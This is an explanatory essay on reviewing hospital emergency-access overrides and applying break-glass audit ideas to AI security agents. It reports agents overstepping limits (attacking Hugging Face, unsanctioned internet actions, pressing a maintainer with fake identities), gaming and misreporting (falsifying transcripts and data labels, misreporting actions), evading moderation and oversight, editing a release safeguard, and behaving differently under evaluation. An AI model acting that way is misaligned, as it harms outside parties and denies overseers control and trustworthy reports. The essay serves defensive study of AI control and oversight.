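A monitor that pauses the agent during the night responds only to what looks wrong at the time. In the morning, somebody still has to establish whether the emergency was real, whether each action was necessary, and whether anyone used the emergency as cover for something else. Yeng and colleagues write that hospitals must check overrides for abuse and follow up clear misuse as a data breach. Misuse is hard to find among thousands of legitimate overrides.

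### Who reviews, and how soon

Fordham University gives its security and DevOps teams 24 hours to review every emergency use of its password vault. This is feasible if such uses are rare. The eight hospitals in central Norway recorded 67 emergency overrides in a month, which one person could review in about 17 hours at 15 minutes each. They also recorded 54,096 general overrides. Reviewing those at the same rate would have required more than 80 people working full time, so the logs were too large to audit in full.

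The reviewer should also be someone other than the person who allowed the access. *Audit-based Compliance Control (AC2) for EHR Systems*, by Dekker, den Hartog and Etalle, describes a hospital with three independent auditors: one of its own, one from a government authority and one who represents patients. In the ransomware case, the duty manager who activated the Isolate level would be an important witness, but she shouldn't judge whether activating it was right.

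### What a random sample catches

A hospital with too many overrides to review can check a random sample, but this works badly for rare abuse. Suppose staff make 10,000 overrides in a year, 10 of them are improper, and the reviewer checks 100. Each improper override has a 99% chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all 10 are left out is about 0.99¹⁰, or 90%, so the reviewer has only about a 10% chance of catching even one.

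Larger samples help, but they soon take a lot of time to review. The hours below are based on five minutes per override, and the chances are based on the reviewer recognising every improper access she sees.

| Overrides checked | Chance of catching at least one of the ten | Reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 8 hours |
| 700 | 52% | 58 hours |
| 1,000 | 65% | 83 hours |
| 2,600 | 95% | 217 hours |
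| 10,000 | 100% | 833 hours |

A small sample is much better at measuring common problems than rare ones. If staff enter a useless reason for one override in ten, a sample of 100 overrides will contain about ten of these, and the hospital will know it has to fix the form.

### Matching access to treatment

Software can narrow the search by looking for evidence that the person who opened the record was caring for the patient. *Nationwide citizen access to their health data* (Nøhr, Parv and colleagues, 2017) describes a national system in Denmark that does this. The system looks for a hospital admission, a payment to the patient's general practitioner, or a visit to a specialist after a referral. If a general practitioner or specialist has opened the record without any such connection, the patient gets a letter. Patients can also read the log of who has accessed their data.

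A patient is well placed to review emergency access to her record because she knows whether she has ever met the doctor who opened it, but the log has to name that doctor. In Australia's national system, the log shows only the organisation, so a patient could not tell that the person reading her record was her neighbour.

Denmark supplements the letters by checking a random sample of log files twice a year. Nøhr and colleagues report that few cases of abuse come to light each year, and that some are serious enough to lead to a sentence. They don't give the size of the sample or the number of letters, so the low number of cases could mean that abuse is rare or that the checks miss most of it.

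A Finnish hospital district tried to confirm treatment relationships automatically for all access, including ordinary access. Ristimäki, Pohjanvuori and Pätsi (2015), in *Preliminary validation of treatment relationship confirmed by event log applications*, combined access logs with referrals, bookings, admissions and staff rotas. The software confirmed an access if the patient, the employee and the recorded event all belonged to the same unit or group of units. On the two days they examined, it failed to confirm these shares of the log entries:

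| Part of the hospital or system | Entries not confirmed |
|---|---|
| Non-surgical care | 1.6% |
| Surgical care | 1.9% |
| Psychiatric care | 2.5% |
| Emergency care | 3.2% |
| Infection reporting system | 5.1% |
| Radiology system | 7.2% |

Together these made up about 2% of all entries, so the software removed most of the manual work. Ristimäki and colleagues stress that the unconfirmed entries are not a count of misuse. They checked the non-surgical ones individually and found that many came from support staff who serve several departments, and that in others the software had grouped the units incorrectly. They describe the results as an example without scientific significance. Still, emergency care had twice the rate of unconfirmed entries that non-surgical care had, because its on-call staff come from different parts of the hospital. The method is therefore weaker in a department where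 staff have good reason to break the glass.

An American project had similar success. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) proposes generating a plain-language explanation for each access, so that patients who read the log can see why a stranger opened their record. If the software finds no explanation and the access looks suspicious, the patient can ask the hospital's compliance office to investigate. According to *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026), such explanations could account for more than 94% of accesses.

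An explanation for opening a record doesn't prove that the access was proper. A nurse may look up a colleague out of curiosity while the colleague is a patient on her ward, and the review software will still find a treatment relationship.

A program could match every isolation by the hospital's agent to an alert about that machine and to the emergency level that permitted it, even across the 90,000 actions that 50 copies might take in an hour. An isolation prompted by a planted alert would pass this test, just as the curious nurse does. But technicians can examine the isolated computers the next day and find out which ones were infected. That gives the reviewer firmer evidence than she usually has about a doctor's reasons for opening a chart.

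### Looking for unusual behaviour

Anomaly detection flags access that differs from a user's normal pattern or from that of similar colleagues. Yeng and colleagues tested several methods on simulated hospital logs. In one comparison the best precision was 0.655, so about a third of the flagged accesses were innocent. In a different set-up, which sorted behaviour into malicious and non-malicious, the best precision was 0.998. Simulated misuse may be much easier to recognise than real misuse, and *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* notes that researchers have rarely tested such methods on real audit logs.

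Even an imperfect detector can be far better than a random sample. Suppose it catches nine of the ten improper overrides and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The reviewer then has about 109 cases to read, nine of them improper. A random sample of the same size would probably contain none. If the hospital has time to review only some of the alerts, it loses part of this advantage. According to *To Warn or Not to Warn* (2019), auditors usually examine a subset of the alerts at the end of each cycle.

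The method works less well for an AI agent. An agent should behave differently during a ransomware attack than on a quiet night, so unusual activity alone is weak evidence that it did something wrong. Comparing it with other copies of the same agent may not help either, because if 50 copies make the same mistake, none of them will look unusual.

### Deterrence instead of prevention

Dekker and colleagues propose a system that relies even more heavily on review. Software checks only the user's identity and a few basic permissions before letting her act. An auditor can later require her to supply a formal proof, based on entries in her log, that the remaining rules allowed what she did. A program then checks the proof.

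In one example, a patient, Alice, arrives at the hospital ill while her doctor is off duty. Dr Diana reads and updates her record, and a nurse gives her medicine on Diana's informal instruction. Neither has authorisation yet. Alice authorises Diana half an hour later, when she feels better, and Diana authorises the nurse at the end of the shift. Both can now justify their actions, and the treatment did not have to wait for permission.

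Dekker and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prevent misuse. It relies on people behaving well because they expect to answer for what they do. In its simplest form, the condition for deterring a selfish, calculating employee is

*p* × *S* > *G*

where *p* is the probability that the hospital detects the misuse, *S* is the cost of the sanction to the employee, and *G* is what she gains.

If the hospital checks 100 of 10,000 overrides, *p* is at most 1%, and the sanction has to be more than 100 times as large as the gain from misuse to deter it. If the reviewer recognises only half of the improper accesses among those checked, the sanction has to be more than 200 times as large. With a matching system that detects half of all misuse, a sanction just over twice the gain would be enough.

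Harsher punishment also has drawbacks. *Audit Games* (2013) models the problem as a game in which a hospital chooses its inspections and its level of punishment, and an employee who knows that strategy decides what to attack. Severe punishment hurts the hospital too, because high fines can make a workplace unpleasant and less productive. In emergency access, a doctor who fears an investigation may also hesitate to open a record that her patient needs her to read.

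A trial at a large American medical centre suggests that detecting unauthorised access and promptly warning the employee can prevent much of the repeat misuse. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports that, between January and July 2018, the centre's monitoring system flagged 444 employees who had opened records without authorisation. On the night they were flagged, 219 of them received an email saying that the centre had identified the access and that unauthorised access was a privacy violation. Only four of the 219 did it again during the trial, compared with 90 of the 225 who received no email.

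The centre disciplined every offender it had identified, but only after the trial was over. Jiang and colleagues don't describe the penalties, but the employees presumably knew they could lose their jobs. The email probably worked by making that risk seem real.

The result is impressive, but it covers only second offences by people who have just learned that somebody noticed the first. In the group without emails, 313 of the 326 repeat violations involved the same patient as before, which suggests the offenders were more likely to be following the case of someone they knew than collecting records to sell. One of the researchers also works for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records.

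### What could deter an AI agent

For an AI agent, the sanction, *S*, is a harder problem than the probability of detection, *p*. Software can record an agent's actions more completely than a clinician's, so *p* could be high if the log is sound. But a hospital can dismiss a nurse, and a regulator can take away her licence, while an AI agent has no salary or career to lose.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face responded to the prospect of an audit, but not in the way an auditor would want. They were doing capture-the-flag exercises, and within hours of setting up their message board they had worked out how to produce the hidden flags without breaking in. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents considered these flags unusable because they wrongly expected a transcript check.

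The imaginary audit therefore discouraged the simplest form of cheating. But the agents then looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. An actor facing a likely sanction can give up the misuse or try to reduce *p*. These agents worked hard to reduce *p*, and did more harm that way than if they had submitted the flags.

Some agents also behaved as if they had nothing left to lose. Those that had already seen a flag by illegitimate means called themselves "poisoned" because they expected to fail anyway. Other agents recruited them, along with agents near the end of their budgets, for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but help the group. Dekker and colleagues warn that their approach works only if a user will not disappear after an illegal action, and they suggest a bail sum or an employment contract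 as a safeguard. An agent whose run ends in ten minutes is like a user who is about to disappear.

There are three main candidates to replace dismissal.

The developer can **retrain the model**, as OpenAI plans to do with methods that identify and discourage unsafe behaviour. This changes the model directly, so it doesn't rely on the agent fearing consequences. But it also depends on the developer detecting misuse. OpenAI found that its training had rewarded some of the conduct behind the attack. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program broke into where the original was stored, copied it, and received a reward for success. Training may strengthen any other misuse that the developer fails to notice in the same way. The hospital also doesn't control retraining, and the agent may have to defend the network again before it is finished.

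**Withdrawing permission** is quicker, and the hospital can do it alone. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible for the attack. Withdrawal prevents further harm by that model, even if the prospect of withdrawal would not have deterred it. But it is a blunter measure than suspending a nurse, whose colleagues can cover her shifts. Copies of a model share its faults, so the hospital might have to withdraw all 50 at once and defend itself without them.

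A milder response may not be enough. OpenAI's agents had also been using a German wiki as a message board, and moderators began deleting their pages in June. Fortune (2026) reports that one agent responded by posting a workaround on a backup page for the others to find. Deleting a page differs from sending a warning, so this case is not directly comparable to the email trial, but it gives little reason to expect agents to react as the hospital employees did.

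**Liability of the deployer.** The law could instead impose the sanction on whoever runs the agent. A company has money and a reputation to lose and can't easily vanish, so sanctions can deter it much as they deter an employee. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record, which expected the case to raise questions about liability. In August the Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents, Axios reports. These investigations don't yet show what a company would have to pay.

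Liability would encourage the hospital to test its emergency levels and limit the agent's reach before an attack, but it wouldn't stop an agent already making a mistake. It could also make the hospital too cautious. If the hospital had to pay for every ward its agent wrongly disconnected, but not for damage from ransomware the agent failed to stop, it would have a financial reason never to activate the Isolate level.

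### When the review comes too late

Reviewing access the next day makes sense if little can go wrong overnight. A doctor who opens one genetic report without good reason has done limited harm by morning. But in the Hugging Face attack, the agents went from running code in a single server process to having administrative access across several of the company's systems in under 13 hours. Even Fordham's 24-hour review would have begun after most of the damage was done.

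The actual review took far longer:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents set up the message board, on which some 1,200 of them exchange over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July |
| 11–13 July | About 700 of the agents take part in the attack on Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack has affected OpenAI's data |
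| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity with the attack, tells Hugging Face and starts containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its agents' involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

Review played no part in ending the attack. Many of the agents' runs stopped on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off the rest the next day. OpenAI linked the runs to the attack a week later.

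On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found a signing key and other material that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to give themselves administrator access again. Cleaning up immediately after the attack might have removed that material. When OpenAI's responders did begin the clean-up, they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

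The review was much more useful for explaining what had happened. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that some of those 198 may be impossible. Of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198. OpenAI also told the software's maker about the flaws the agents had exploited, so that the maker could protect its other customers. The outside investigators established that the agents were mostly trying to understand the scorer, a motive that is harder to identify from network logs than from the agents' reasoning.

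Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and about $400,000 worth of computing credits analysing roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. This was too much for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates to be covered and agreed with the investigators to leave out its safeguards, its own investigation and its plans for preventing another attack. According to The Decoder, METR had called in July, before this investigation began, for AI companies to log such incidents systematically and for independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones or at least review the findings.

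A case involving an online portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people, moved even more slowly. The access took place on 18 June 2026 but came to light only in August, and the government received a report on 10 September, 84 days after the access. A report that late can still help someone fix a weakness, but it comes too late for them to cancel a stolen password before anyone uses it.

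The hospital therefore needs to limit how much can happen before its review. A shared action budget sets that limit however late the reviewer starts. The hospital could also require a completed review before anyone activates the same level again. If a second attack came the following night, it would need a shorter check that a reviewer could finish in an hour. This check would cover the machines the agent isolated, any accounts it created and any requests the system refused.

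## Restrictions that exist because the agent is not fully trusted

After an attack, the hospital would search its network for accounts that its own AI agent had created. It has no such reason to search after a doctor breaks the glass, because the rules she overrides mostly protect patients' privacy, and nobody wrote them out of fear that she would attack the hospital. When she reads a genetic report reserved for specialists, the patient loses some privacy and may get better care, but the hospital can trust her as much as it did before.

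Break-glass access assumes that trust. Some restrictions on an AI agent resemble the doctor's, and lifting them in an emergency is fairly safe. Others exist because the agent might misread the evidence, do more than anyone wanted, or pursue an aim that its operators don't share. Ransomware on the network doesn't make the agent any more reliable, so it is a weaker reason to lift these restrictions than the first kind.

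### Ordinary restrictions and trust restrictions

Ordinary restrictions protect privacy, control costs or keep work orderly, while trust restrictions guard against the agent's own errors or aims. The hospital can tell them apart by imagining an agent that always does what the security team would want. It would let that agent isolate machines, so the restriction on isolating them is a trust restriction. It would still keep the agent out of patient records, because privacy rules limit access even for trustworthy people.

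If a hospital's AI agent reaches its monthly limit on computing costs during an attack at night, the hospital can raise the limit and pay the bill. The extra spending is no riskier then than during the day. Letting the agent isolate machines is also more valuable during an attack, but it is riskier because the hospital would be removing a safeguard when the fewest people are available to catch a mistake. The administrators are asleep, the duty manager can't easily judge the agent's evidence, and the attacker may have planted some of it.

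Urgency may also affect what the agent does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulated safety test in which a user asked Astra to make emergency changes to some software and release them without review. A safeguard allowed releases only from the main version of the code. Astra added an exception to it, then tried to release the changes. OpenAI classed this as behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Astra was arguably following the user's request to skip the review, but nobody had told it to change the safeguard, and the exception could have let later changes through as well.

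### Sorting the ransomware agent's restrictions

The hospital's security team might sort the agent's restrictions like this:

| Restriction | Main reason | Type | During an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly limit on computing costs | Cost | Ordinary | Raise it |
| Changes only in the weekly maintenance window | Order | Ordinary | Suspend it |
| No access to patient records | Privacy | Ordinary | Keep it, since the agent rarely needs them |
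| No access to every machine's logs | Privacy, and passwords the agent might find | Both | Lift it once software has removed the passwords |
| No isolating machines | The agent may choose the wrong ones | Trust | Lift it for named wards, up to a fixed number |
| No disabling accounts | The agent may lock out the people who could stop it | Trust | Lift it only for accounts that a person confirms |
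| No open internet access | Planted instructions, and harm to outsiders | Trust | Keep it |
| No changes to its own permissions, log or monitor | Nobody could then detect or stop a mistake | Trust | Keep it |

The duty manager can't tell at night which restrictions exist because the agent is not fully trusted, since a restriction looks the same to her whatever its purpose. The security team should therefore write down the reason when it sets each restriction. If nobody remembers the reason, it is safer to assume the restriction is there because of distrust and keep it in place, since keeping an unnecessary cost limit for an hour usually does little harm.

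Vetted access for cyber defenders is complicated by the fact that a developer's safeguards can restrict both malicious users and the agent itself. When OpenAI approves a hospital for reduced safeguards, it has satisfied itself that the hospital is a genuine defender, but this doesn't show whether the agent will stay within its task. The system card for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes safeguards against both malicious users and "unauthorized actions by models during otherwise legitimate work". A hospital that gets such safeguards reduced so that it can analyse ransomware may also lose some protection against its own agent.

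### The comparison with malicious insiders

One could object that hospitals and companies have never fully trusted their staff either. NIST recommends dual authorisation partly because an administrator may be dishonest, and some hospital staff in Norway admitted snooping in patient records. On this view, break-glass access already handles users who might misuse it, and the agent is another such user.

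This is partly true, but an employer can check each administrator's references and watch how she works for a year before giving her the combination to a safe. If she turns out to be dishonest, the employer learns little about her colleagues, because people mostly fail separately. Copies of an AI model have the same training, so a fault in one is probably present in all of them.

The difference affects the worst case more than the average. Suppose each of 50 administrators independently has a 1% chance of abusing emergency powers during an attack. There is about a 40% chance that at least one does so, but only about a one in 7,000 chance that five or more do. If instead 50 copies of an agent share a fault, and the attack has a 1% chance of triggering it in all of them, the expected number of abuses is the same, 0.5 per attack. But the hospital can usually survive one dishonest administrator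 because the other 49 can lock him out, whereas if all 50 copies go wrong together, none of them will raise the alarm.

These are extreme cases. One phishing email can deceive a whole department, and copies of a model that see different evidence may act differently.

### Testing a model thousands of times

The hospital or the developer can test an AI model in thousands of simulated ransomware attacks before a real emergency, which no hospital could do with a new employee. If an agent completed 3,000 independent trials without once exceeding its scope, the hospital could be fairly confident that the agent exceeds its scope less than 0.1% of the time in such conditions, because at a true rate of 0.1% there would be only a 5% chance of 3,000 clean trials. More generally, *n* clean trials support an upper limit of about 3/*n* on that rate.

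Large tests can find faults that small ones miss. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Astra before its release, ran it 10,000 times through a simulated research task. According to OpenAI, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of these runs. At that rate, a test of 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of missing this behaviour.

Developers can also examine past behaviour on a scale that no employer could match. To look for more incidents like the four in its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic had Claude review all 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access.

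The drawback is that a model may notice it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one of its higher reasoning settings and in 50.6% at the highest. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. Employees also behave well when the boss is watching, but an employer can observe them for years and in much more varied conditions.

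### AISI's 122 test runs

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) give some idea of how often recent agents exceed their authority. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a capture-the-flag cybersecurity challenge in July 2026, including Mythos 5's failed attack on a real software project. AISI tested agents based on seven models. It gave them internet access and ran them without the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full abilities.

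AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, the attack on the software project, Mythos 5 used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the attempt.

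The test conditions probably made overreach more likely. Faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope. The instructions listed the networks agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but according to OpenAI they did not explain how agents could use the internet. Some agents overreached even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly, so these faults are only part of the explanation. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that their actions were real.

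Mythos 5 overreached in about one run in five, which is evidence against the extreme view that copies of a model all fail together. But the nine runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. Similarly, one of the hospital's copies could mistakenly leave a working login where the others will find it.

Detection was slow compared with the length of an emergency grant. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert. It had no real-time monitoring designed for this test and is now adding some.

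### AISI's simulated attacks

AISI later built a simulation based on incidents like these. Other AI models generated the responses to each agent's commands, so no agent could reach a real system. The agent faced a hard cybersecurity challenge that previous attempts had failed to solve, and it had internet access that seemed accidental. With its cyber classifiers off, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

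Clearer instructions made this misbehavior much rarer but didn't eliminate it. In the AISI results that OpenAI published, Astra did this in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12% doesn't match the 29.2%, so AISI presumably used different conditions or counted something different.

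Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when its own reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. In a hospital, if the duty manager's phone automatically tells callers to use their judgement until she is back, the agent might read that as permission to isolate a ward. She should therefore give approval by changing a setting in the access system, so that the agent can't gain access by misreading a message.

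AISI considers awareness of the simulation the main limitation of these results, and it could bias them either way. Astra may have attacked only because it recognised that the targets were fake, in which case the rates overstate the danger. It may also have behaved better than usual because it suspected a test. Models can also mistake real systems for simulated ones, as Mythos 5 convinced itself that real systems were part of a simulation. Similarly, an agent at a hospital that holds regular ransomware drills might mistake a real attack for another drill.

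OpenAI's own test ranks the two models in the opposite order. The test draws on the Hugging Face incident and measures whether a model exceeds its scope when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that, without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Both rankings may be accurate. Developers work hardest on failures they already know about, so a test based on one of those failures may make a newer model look safer than it is in other situations. AISI similarly says that its own methods are good at finding repeats of past incidents but can miss new kinds of failure.

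### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

Test results can also go out of date when the developer changes the model. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The model also sometimes failed to report its actions accurately.

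The same model was better at finishing complex tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it had become less likely to stop before finishing a job, but could continue without asking and use outside services even when that was unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within scope.

The hospital has the same difficulty. It wants the agent to try another route when a network switch doesn't respond, but to stop when the switch rejects its credential. Both may look to the agent like a failed command while it is trying to save the hospital.

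OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to results quoted by thezvi, it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests but showed more signs of knowing it was being tested. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that by then OpenAI had resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI chose to add this trust restriction even though it can test these models more thoroughly than any customer can.

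An updated agent may be less cautious than the previous one, so a hospital should repeat its tests after every change of model and keep the emergency levels off until the agent passes.

### When widening is worth the risk

The hospital can compare the harm that wider permissions would prevent with the harm they might cause. Let *A* be the loss that widening averts, *q* the chance that the agent overreaches, and *H* the damage if it does. On average, widening is worthwhile when

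*A* > *q* × *H*

Suppose, with invented figures, that widening the agent's permissions would avert a $2 million loss and that an overreach would cause $10 million of damage. Widening is then worthwhile if the chance of overreach is below 20%. The expected damage is $630,000 at the 6.3% that AISI measured for GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.92 million at Astra's 29.2%, so widening is worthwhile only for GPT-5.6 Sol.

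OpenAI's results would lead to different decisions. Besides the scope test, OpenAI tried the models on office tasks with ambiguous instructions, and its simulation, which replayed internal coding tasks, also gives a rate of serious misbehaviour for each model. If the hospital took each rate as its agent's chance of overreach, the expected damage would be as follows:

| Source of the rate | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
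|---|---|---|
| AISI's simulated attacks | $630,000 | $2.92 million |
| OpenAI's test with difficult or impossible tasks | $4.8 million | $0 |
| OpenAI's office tasks, with instructions on when to ask the user | $800,000 | $300,000 |
| OpenAI's replayed coding tasks | $13,500 | $6,300 |

Only the first two rows contain a figure above $2 million, and they favour different models. These rates only illustrate the arithmetic, because none of them measures how likely a hospital's agent is to overreach while fighting ransomware. AISI's agents were told to attack something and ran without their usual classifiers. The coding tasks were ordinary work, and each test covered only the last part of a conversation. The hospital would need to measure the rate in trials that resemble its own emergency, with its own instructions and safeguards.

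The hospital should count only the additional loss that widening the agent's permissions would prevent. If the broker's tested playbooks would already save $1.5 million of the $2 million, widening saves only another $500,000. The break-even chance of overreach then falls from 20% to 5%, so even a 6.3% chance is too high.

The damage also depends on how capable the agent is. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra gained control of a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The simulated company had no security staff, and its network was small and partly misconfigured, so the result doesn't show that these models could take over a real hospital. But it is a reason for a higher *H* for Astra than for Sol, because a more capable agent may get much further once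 it exceeds its scope.

The calculation also changes with the number of copies. If 50 copies each had an independent 6.3% chance of overreaching, the chance that at least one did would be about 96%. If a single overreach costs $10 million, the expected damage would be at least $9.6 million. If the copies all failed together, the chance would stay at 6.3%, but the damage would probably be greater, and widening would stop being worthwhile once that damage exceeded about $32 million. The hospital could reduce both risks by giving wider permissions to only one or two copies.

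Limiting the agent's actions can reduce *H*. If allowing it only a few reversible isolations kept the worst damage to $3 million, the expected damage at 29.2% would be about $880,000, and widening its permissions would be worthwhile even for Astra. This works only if the agent can't get around the limit.

With the original figures and a 6.3% chance of overreach, a hospital that refuses to widen the AI's permissions loses an average of $1.37 million more in each attack than one that agrees. A small hospital that could not survive a $10 million loss might still reasonably refuse, and money is a poor measure of harm to patients. But refusing isn't necessarily the cautious choice, because some of the extra loss would fall on patients, for instance when ambulances have to take them to a hospital further away.
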